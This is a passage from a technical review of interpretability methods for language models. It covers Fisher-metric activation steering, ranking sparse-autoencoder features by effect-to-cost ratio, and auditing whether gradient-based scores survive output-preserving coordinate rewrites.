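The test covered 11 models from six families, with three steering objectives, three depths and 12 contexts per objective. For each of the 1,188 combinations, Picozzi computed the ratio first, then applied both steps at three sizes, adjusting their lengths until they had the same effect on the objective. Of the 3,564 measurements, 3,515 met the criteria for numerical precision and matched effects.

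The median ratio of measured to predicted advantage was 0.967, with a 95% interval of 0.957–0.975. The prediction also held across small and large advantages, with a slope of 0.982 on logarithmic axes. The measured cost is the KL divergence of the model's whole prediction, so it includes the intended change, although Picozzi calls it off-target.

The measured advantage fell further below the prediction as the steps grew. At relative step sizes of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.10, the geometric means of the measured-to-predicted ratio were 0.918, 0.860 and 0.755, and the ratio fell with step size in every model. At the largest step size, a predicted tenfold advantage would typically be about 7.6-fold. All three means are below the overall median, which suggests that the advantage fell far short of the prediction in a minority of cases.

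The missing part comes from higher-order terms in the KL divergence. One part of the third-order term depends on how skewed the changes in the words' scores are. Another depends on the curvature of the later layers, which doesn't affect the second-order term. On four prompts with Pythia-410M, the first part alone had an average error of 0.345, and adding the second reduced it to 0.018. The higher-order terms probably affect the natural gradient more than the raw gradient. For the same first-order effect, the natural gradient step is at least as long in Euclidean terms and has a smaller second-order KL term, so an error of a given size is a larger share of the total.

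Both costs in the ratio come from the same Taylor expansion, so agreement is guaranteed for small enough steps. Picozzi also checked the expansion directly with 99 small displacements, and the measured KL divergence was 0.948–1.224 times the predicted one, with a median of 1.000. The larger test therefore mainly shows that the approximation still works fairly well at the step sizes used, which is useful for deciding whether to compute the Fisher metric for a particular objective and layer.

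The average advantage was 11.8-fold a quarter of the way through the network, 11.1-fold halfway and 6.6-fold at three quarters. Wang and colleagues also found that the advantage declined with depth on the 8B models, although it was much smaller there.

### From one prediction to other prompts

The cost ratio concerns a single prediction, but a user who steers a model usually wants its behaviour elsewhere to stay the same. Picozzi therefore averaged G over four reference prompts and, for each objective (preferring true statements or avoiding flattery), computed one activation change from four other prompts. On eight new prompts per objective, this change moved the average score in the intended direction in all 24 combinations of four models, two objectives and three strengths. The smallest average shift was only 0.013 in log-odds.

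For the same effect on the prompts used to compute the change, the raw gradient caused 2.9–6.3 times as much KL divergence on continuations of the reference prompts as the averaged metric did. A Fisher metric computed from the steering prompts alone caused at least 2.1 times as much. The same reference prompts defined the averaged metric, so the result shows that the method limits divergence on those prompts but is weaker evidence about other text.

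Lower divergence also does not necessarily mean better performance. In Picozzi's tests on instruction-tuned models, a 20-question multiple-choice check showed no difference between Fisher and Euclidean steering, although their off-target divergences on Qwen2 differed by a factor of 36–50. Each question was worth five percentage points, so the check could have missed a moderate difference in ability.

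### Applying a gradient to a feature

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h by a constant plus a sum of learned arrays dⱼ, called decoder vectors, each multiplied by a coefficient zⱼ. Training keeps the approximation close to h and nearly all the coefficients at zero, so only a few features contribute to each approximation.

Removing a feature by setting its coefficient to zero is called an ablation. It moves the reconstructed activation by

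Δh = −zⱼdⱼ,

so a decoder vector is a displacement. The first-order effect of the ablation on the target score is the pairing q·Δh = −zⱼ(q·dⱼ), which needs no metric. It stays the same if a developer re-encodes the layer linearly, or doubles dⱼ and halves zⱼ. This is attribution patching, with the ablated activation as the second input.

Reading an activation with a decoder vector uses a displacement as a covector, which relies on the Euclidean metric. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) does this to find the attention heads that drive a feature. It projects the activation h onto the feature's decoder vector dⱼ and differentiates h·dⱼ with respect to earlier parts of the network. The encoder weights that compute zⱼ from h already form a covector, so using them instead would avoid relying on the metric.

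The features themselves also depend on a metric. The standard training loss, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives it, is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

where x is the activation, x̂ its reconstruction, and h here stands for the list of coefficients. The decoder vectors have a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the coefficients and lengthen the vectors to reduce the penalty. Both the squared error and the fixed length are Euclidean. Training an autoencoder on re-encoded activations could therefore produce different features, even though the pairing needs no metric once the features exist.

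### Effect size and specificity

A feature can have a large effect on a target score because it changes the whole prediction. To find out how specific the effect is, we need to compare it with a measure of the total change.

A gradient alone cannot estimate the total cost of an intervention if we measure it by KL divergence. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) explains that the first derivative of the divergence is zero at the original prediction, so attribution patching would estimate zero for every feature. The paper therefore runs real ablations. The Fisher cost, ½ΔhᵀGΔh, estimates the divergence to second order.

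Take q = (1, 1) and G = diag(9, 1) again, and suppose that ablating feature A moves the activation by (0.2, 0) and ablating feature B moves it by (0, 0.1):

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the score, q·Δh | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Fisher cost, ½ΔhᵀGΔh | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| Effect-to-cost ratio, (q·Δh)²/(ΔhᵀGΔh) | 0.11 | 1 |

Feature A has twice the effect of feature B, but B has nine times as much squared effect per unit of cost. A is therefore the better choice for finding the features that matter most to a prediction, and B for changing the score without disturbing the rest.

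The effect-to-cost ratio equals 1/Π(Δh), the reciprocal of the quantity in the steering prediction. Doubling a feature's coefficient doubles its effect and quadruples its cost, so the ratio depends only on the direction of the displacement. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the ratio is largest when Δh points along the natural gradient or directly against it. Ranking features by this ratio in a given context therefore ranks them by how closely they align with the natural gradient under G, and it doesn't require inverting G.

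Picozzi tested these scores on an autoencoder for layer 12 of Pythia-410M that keeps 32 features active per token. One set of contexts served to select features and the tokens they were expected to affect. The test then used 18 separate groups of contexts, in which 57 of the 71 selected features were active, for a total of 303 ablations. The table gives rank correlations with the measured outcomes:

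| Measured outcome | Fisher-based score | Comparison score |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of the whole prediction | Fisher cost: 0.997 | Activation magnitude: 0.896 |
| Share of the probability change on the selected tokens | Effect-to-cost ratio: 0.935 | Attribution patching: 0.506 |
| Agreement with the expected signs of the changes | Effect-to-cost ratio: 0.746 | Attribution patching: 0.354 |
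| Size of the effect on the objective | Effect-to-cost ratio: 0.525 | Attribution patching: 0.987 |

The pairing estimates the size of the effect, and dividing by the Fisher cost discards information about that size, so the last row is not a failure of the metric. The order reverses in the second row because a share depends on the total as well as the target.

### How much follows by construction?

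The Fisher cost is the second-order approximation of the divergence that Picozzi measured, so the correlation of 0.997 is largely a test of that approximation. The two quantities must agree as ablations become smaller. The experiment shows that removing a whole feature is usually a small enough change for the approximation to work, at least in this model and layer. The approximation could have failed, since either quantity can be the larger one, as Entesari and colleagues point out. But a rank correlation only measures order, so if the divergences span several orders of magnitude, even errors of 20 or 30% would change few ranks.

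The baseline of 0.896 is high for a related reason. The Fisher cost of an ablation is

½zⱼ² · dⱼᵀGdⱼ.

For a single feature, it grows with the square of the activation as long as dⱼᵀGdⱼ stays roughly constant between contexts. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) proves a similar relation in a simplified linear model with Gaussian noise, where the influence of ablating a feature is proportional to its average squared activation, with a different constant for each feature. The Fisher metric supplies those constants and their variation between contexts. With unit-length decoder vectors, activation magnitude equals the Euclidean length of Δh, so the first row of the table effectively compares the Fisher and Euclidean metrics. The difference of 0.101 (95% interval 0.069–0.136) is a better measure of what the Fisher metric adds than the 0.997.

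The correlation of 0.935 is less automatic, because the share of absolute probability change is not a KL divergence. But that share and the effect-to-cost ratio both divide a change in the target by a total, while attribution patching has no such division. A stricter comparison would divide the attribution patching score by the Euclidean length of Δh. In the example above, the divided score would be 1 for both features, while their Fisher-based ratios differ by a factor of nine. Without such a comparison, the experiment supports measuring specificity relative to total change, but does not show how much of the improvement comes from the Fisher metric.

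Computing the estimate for one feature requires a derivative through the later layers, which takes about as much work as running those layers with the feature ablated. With 32 active features per token, a researcher could therefore ablate each one and measure the divergence exactly. The estimate saves more work when there are thousands of candidate displacements at one position. Picozzi's low-rank method restricts the prediction to its most likely tokens and runs one backward pass for each. After that, scoring another displacement takes little compute.

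### Evidence from other attribution studies

The closest independent test concerns image pixels and does not favour the Fisher metric on its own. *FRInGe* compares two versions of its method without spatial smoothing, one following the Fisher direction and the other the Euclidean direction. The Fisher version had the worse average in all 24 comparisons (six networks, four pixel tests each), by 0.007–0.023. These differences are small compared with the confidence intervals. The two versions' settings were also tuned separately, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the metric. A Euclidean version with the same smoothing as the full method would help separate the metric's effect from that of the smoothing.

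One test measured whether the sizes of the attributions match the recovery in confidence as pixels return. On five of the six networks, the full method with smoothing had a higher average on this test than all ten existing methods. But Blur Integrated Gradients did better on the tests that mainly depend on the ranking of pixels. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that this may be partly because those tests also blur the image. The full method took roughly 5 to 22 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps.

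These results are compatible with Picozzi's because they concern different outcomes. A metric that estimates KL divergence should help predict KL divergence, but it won't necessarily produce a path through images that ranks pixels better.

Results on sparse autoencoders give another reason not to rank features by total change. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that features with large ablation effects often reconstruct a single dominant component of the activation and depend on the random seed used in training. The Fisher cost predicts ablation effects closely, so ranking by it would probably select many of the same features. Large activations also dominate the squared error, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the dominant component well and still have substantial errors in the rest.

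Even without a metric, gradients can improve on activation statistics. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares gradient attributions with the effects implied by probes that read feature activations. On GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected cases had a non-negligible attribution even though the probe implied little or no change. One reason is that a feature can act at a position in the text that the probe doesn't read.

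Specificity can also be measured directly. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) ablated 50 features in each of two models of gene activity and compared the output changes for genes that matched a feature's label with those for other genes. The median ratio of the first change to the second was 2.36 in Geneformer but 0.98 in scGPT, where no feature exceeded 2. This measure uses raw output scores instead of a Fisher metric, so rescaling some genes' scores could change it.

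A single rank may not suit a feature in every context. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ablated the same features of Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded the changes in every word's score. The changes rarely pointed in a consistent direction. Features for facts about cities more often had effects confined to a few directions, while those for copying or following a rule mostly had scattered effects. We would expect this of a copying feature, since the word it promotes depends on the text. A score based on a fixed set of words could rate such a feature as unspecific even if it promotes exactly the right word each time. Recomputing both q and G in each context would avoid this, but the resulting rank would describe the feature's role in that context only.

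## How can a researcher test whether a result depends on coordinates?

A researcher can rewrite the model so that it computes the same function in other coordinates, rerun the whole analysis and see whether the conclusion changes. This is more reliable than predicting the change from the transformation laws for vectors and covectors. Those laws work for a simple score, but a published ranking of features or attention heads usually comes from several steps, such as averaging, normalising and applying a threshold, and it is easy to overlook the one that uses a metric.

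### The audit step by step

The procedure below combines the recipe Cain used for hidden activations with the checklist in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, where Bum Jun Kim audits gradients with respect to a network's weights.

1. Choose a rewriting that preserves the outputs exactly. An approximate one changes the function as well as the coordinates, so it can't separate the two effects.
2. Rewrite the model. If a layer is to store h' = Dh + t instead of h, replace the next layer's weights W by WD^(-1) and its bias b by b − WD^(-1)t.
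3. Run both versions on the same data. Record the largest difference between their output scores and the share of predictions that differ. If the differences exceed rounding error, discard the run.
4. Convert any points and directions that the analysis takes as given. A baseline p becomes Dp + t, a displacement v becomes Dv, and a probe β becomes D^(-T)β.
5. Recompute the score from the rewritten model with the same code.
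6. Compare the scores, and then the decisions based on them.
7. Repeat the test with mild and strong rewritings, and with a score that should not change.

Step 3 needs high numerical precision, since Mazaheri found that 16-bit arithmetic alone caused a drift of about 3% in an exact rewriting.

Step 4 makes the comparison fair. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that adding v to the original activations gives the same outputs as adding Av to activations re-encoded by A. Adding v to both would therefore compare two different interventions. The same reasoning applies to the baseline in the experiments with shifted MNIST digits.

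If a program uses the identity matrix as its metric in every coordinate system, the audit should keep the identity matrix after the change of coordinates, because the audit is meant to test that choice. Converting the metric as well would guarantee that the results agree and hide the program's dependence on coordinates.

Step 6 includes decisions as well as scores because decisions can change even when the ranking of scores barely does. Some forms of private training limit each example's influence by shrinking any gradient longer than a threshold. In Kim's tests on DistilBERT, a small text classifier, strong rescaling barely changed the ranking of examples by gradient length (average rank correlation 0.998). But it changed the lengths themselves, so with the original threshold, the decision whether to shrink a gradient changed for 19% of examples on average.

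### Scaling queries by c and keys by 1/c

Some changes to a model's weights leave its outputs the same, such as multiplying an attention head's query weights by c and its key weights by 1/c. This rescaling divides the gradient with respect to the query weights by c and multiplies the gradient with respect to the key weights by c.

Suppose we rank heads by the length of this gradient, taking the query and key weights together. Let a and b be the squared lengths of the two parts before rescaling. Afterwards, the squared score is

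S² = a/c² + bc².

The squared score has a minimum of 2√(ab) and grows without limit as c becomes very large or very small. If one head has a = b = 1 and another has a = b = 4, their squared scores at c = 1 are 2 and 8. Scaling the first head by c = 3 raises its squared score to about 9.1, above the second head's 8.

Kim proves that this works for any number of heads and any desired ranking, as long as all the gradients are nonzero and each head can have its own c. Kim chooses target scores in the desired order, all above the heads' minimum values, and solves for each c separately. On one layer of DistilBERT, this construction reversed the ranking of all 12 heads using scales between 0.16 and 4.5, and no output score changed by more than 0.00001. The function therefore does not constrain the ranking. When several heads share one set of keys, they must also share c, so the theorem applies to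 groups of heads instead of single heads.

### What changed in trained models

Kim ran 66 audits on seven text classifiers. Each audit rescaled the heads of one layer by different amounts, using either queries and keys or another pair of weight matrices that can be rescaled in the same way. No prediction changed, but a median of only one of the top three heads by raw gradient length stayed in the top three. Two random sets of three heads from the 12 in each layer would have the same median overlap.

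The amount of disagreement depends on the scales. In a separate series on DistilBERT, the average overlap was 0.79 with scales between 0.5 and 2, and 0.51 with scales between 0.125 and 10. Random sets would average 0.25. In the eight models that Kim checked, scales between 0.84 and 1.08 were enough to make the paired weights equally long, so ordinary trained models are closer to balance than even the mild test suggests. However, some tools for compressing models rescale weights before storing them at lower precision, so a later ranking of heads by gradient can depend on scales chosen for another purpose.

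To see whether the disagreement matters, Kim pruned the models by removing the 15% of heads with the smallest gradients. The largest effect in 14 such whole-model audits came from ELECTRA, a text classifier that labelled film reviews as positive or negative with 95.18% accuracy. The rule removed 22 heads from the original and 22 from a strongly rescaled copy, and 18 of these were the same in both. After pruning, the original's accuracy was 50.92%, about the same as guessing, and the copy's was 94.84%. The original had lost every head in its last layer, while the copy had kept two of them.

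The trained scales gave the worse result here, so they are not necessarily the right ones. This case is extreme, however. With another classifier, RoBERTa, on the same reviews, rescaling also changed which heads the rule removed, but the accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. On a paraphrase recognition task, mild rescaling produced a gap of 17.89 points.

### Why input gradients pass this test

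Rescaling paired weights preserves the function from inputs to outputs, so the input gradient stays the same. Kim confirmed this on an image classifier, where the cosine similarity between the input gradients before and after rescaling was at least 0.99998 for each of 32 images. Passing this test doesn't show whether a result would change if the inputs were re-encoded. The table assumes that the first layer's weights absorb the re-encoding.

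| Gradient with respect to | Rescaling queries and keys | Re-encoding the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Same | Changes, except under a shift |
| First-layer weights | Same | Changes |
| Residual stream | Same | Same |
| Queries and keys | Changes | Same |
| Query and key weights | Changes | Same |

An activation gradient changes only if the rewriting changes that activation's coordinates. Researchers who report that a score "passed" the audit should therefore say which rewriting they used.

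### Comparing the remedies

When a score fails the audit, there are four common ways to repair it or replace it.

| Remedy | Main cost | What remains to be chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Score built from pairings | One backward pass | The displacement or baseline |
| Canonical coordinates | Rescaling or whitening beforehand | The convention that fixes them |
| Direct ablation | One forward pass per component | The component and its replacement value |
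| Stated metric | From almost nothing to many backward passes | The metric and any damping |

Multiplying each weight by its gradient entry and adding the products gives a pairing, which doesn't change under any invertible mixing of a head's query coordinates if the key weights compensate. The pairing estimates the effect of shrinking the weights to a baseline of zero, and its positive and negative terms can cancel. Kim tests a related score that multiplies the length of a block of weights by the length of its gradient. This score gave the same top three heads in all 66 audits, but because it is a product of lengths, it can change when coordinates mix. Several established pruning scores already multiply activations or weights by gradients, and the scale c cancels in them. Kim's negative results concern raw gradient lengths, so they don't show that these scores fail.

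**Canonical coordinates.** A researcher can also put every version of the model into the same standard form before measuring anything. Kim balances each pair of weight matrices by rescaling them to the same length, which needs no extra gradients and gave identical decisions in all 66 audits. The decisions can agree without being better, though. When Kim removed heads from RoBERTa in four rounds, the two unbalanced versions ended with accuracies of 89.22% and 89.95% on the paraphrase task, while both balanced versions ended with 88.24%.

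For hidden activations, Cain describes whitening as a canonical choice. If two versions of a layer differ by an invertible matrix, whitening makes them equal up to a rotation or reflection. Cosines between whitened activations are then the same in both versions, but individual entries may differ in size. Whitening amounts to using the data covariance metric, so the result depends on the dataset.

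Direct ablation means removing a head and measuring the change in output. It uses no gradient, and it selected the same top three heads in all 66 of Kim's audits. The researcher still has to decide what to put in the head's place, which is the baseline problem again. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for an activation and lists alternatives, including the average activation, the activation from another input and the constant that minimises the model's loss.

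An ablation test must also remove the same component in both coordinate systems. Developers often fine-tune a model by adding a product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, and some then save space by deleting a column of B and the matching row of A. Replacing B with BG and A with G^(-1)A, for an invertible matrix G, preserves the product but mixes the columns. Kim proves that, when B has at least two columns, deleting "column 1" can then change the product by an arbitrarily large amount. This ablation doesn't require a metric, but its result still depends on the choice of axes.

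Even for attention heads, the result of an ablation can depend on how it is implemented. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares a naive way of zeroing a head with one that acts before the output projection mixes the heads. On a copying task, the two methods' effects were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their five most important heads did not overlap. Later layers can also compensate for a missing component, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) explains, so a small effect doesn't prove that the component was unimportant in the intact model.

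A large ablation effect also needs a comparison. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) examines how much of an ablation's effect any perturbation of the same size at the same place would have caused. This control is useful, but comparing sizes requires a metric, so the control depends on a choice that ablation seemed to avoid.

If the question is about length or steepness, which no pairing or ablation can answer, the researcher can name a metric and convert it along with the coordinates. For a product of two weight matrices, Kim gives a gradient length that stays the same under every invertible linear change of the coordinates between them. Computing it takes only small matrix calculations after the backward pass. However, it gives one score for the whole product, so it cannot rank individual columns. It also measures the product matrix by Euclidean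 length, so it still depends on the coordinates of the layers on either side.

Researchers can compare models without relying on the coordinates of hidden layers by using a metric on the models' outputs. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* measures how far apart two contexts are by the Fisher distance between a model's next-word predictions, and checks whether different models rank pairs of contexts in the same order. The average rank agreement among ten models was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between middle-layer activations. When Picozzi rewrote the hidden layers without changing the predictions, the prediction-based measure stayed the same and the activation-based measure got worse. But distances between predictions don't show where in a network a computation takes place.

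### What to report

Yao and colleagues propose that a claim about a model's representations should specify:

- the object, such as a gradient, a probe or a difference of averages;
- the space it belongs to, which determines how it transforms;
- the procedure that produced it;
- the place in the network where the researcher read the activation;
- the transformations under which the claim should still hold.

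The researcher also needs to state exactly which property they claim the object has. The strength of the claim depends on which transformations are permitted. A claim that only has to hold under rotations is easier to satisfy but weaker. The permitted transformations must include at least every change of coordinates that the architecture's weights can absorb.

The rule applies to an analysis as a whole. A difference of averages needs no metric, but comparing it with another direction by cosine permits only coordinate changes that are rotations, reflections or uniform scaling. Using its length to set a steering strength rules out scaling as well. Yao and colleagues find that the meaning of a difference of averages changes within a study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, who add it to the activations at its full length but use only its direction when removing it. Both operations are legitimate,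 but they use different objects, and Arditi and colleagues present them as evidence for a single refusal direction.

The claim "the gradient points toward the concept direction" leaves unclear which output the gradient belongs to, whether the concept direction is a displacement or a probe, and what "toward" means. If both are arrays from the same layer, a researcher would probably support the claim with the cosine between them. The next table shows what happens to that cosine in a layer of two ReLU units when we rescale the first unit. Here q is the gradient, and v is the concept direction, computed as a difference of averages.

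| First activation multiplied by | q | v | Pairing q·v | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 1) | (1, 4) | 8 | 0.47 |
| 4 | (1, 1) | (4, 4) | 8 | 1.00 |
| 40 | (0.1, 1) | (40, 4) | 8 | 0.20 |

The same model supports "exactly aligned" and "weakly aligned", but moving along v raises the output at the same rate in every row. A version that someone could check would be:

"Let q be the gradient of the log-odds of 'queen' over 'king' with respect to the residual stream after layer 12, at the last word of the prompt. Let v be the average activation at that same point on 500 texts about women minus the average on 500 texts about men. q·v is positive on at least 95% of 200 new prompts, and this holds under any invertible linear change of activation coordinates, with or without a shift."

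The layer and the numbers are only an illustration. Because q is a covector and v is a displacement, pairing them needs no metric. A researcher can test the claim by adding a small multiple of v to the layer's activation and measuring how the log-odds change. If the concept direction were a probe β instead, q·β would depend on the coordinates.

The rewritten sentence is weaker than the original may have intended. To claim that v is close to the direction of steepest increase, the researcher has to choose a metric G and report the cosine between G^(-1)q and v under it:

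q·v / √((qᵀG^(-1)q)(vᵀGv)).

The denominator is always positive, so the sign of this cosine is the same for every G. The claim that the gradient points toward the concept direction therefore doesn't depend on the metric if it means only that the angle is less than 90 degrees. Any claim about how small the angle is must specify G.
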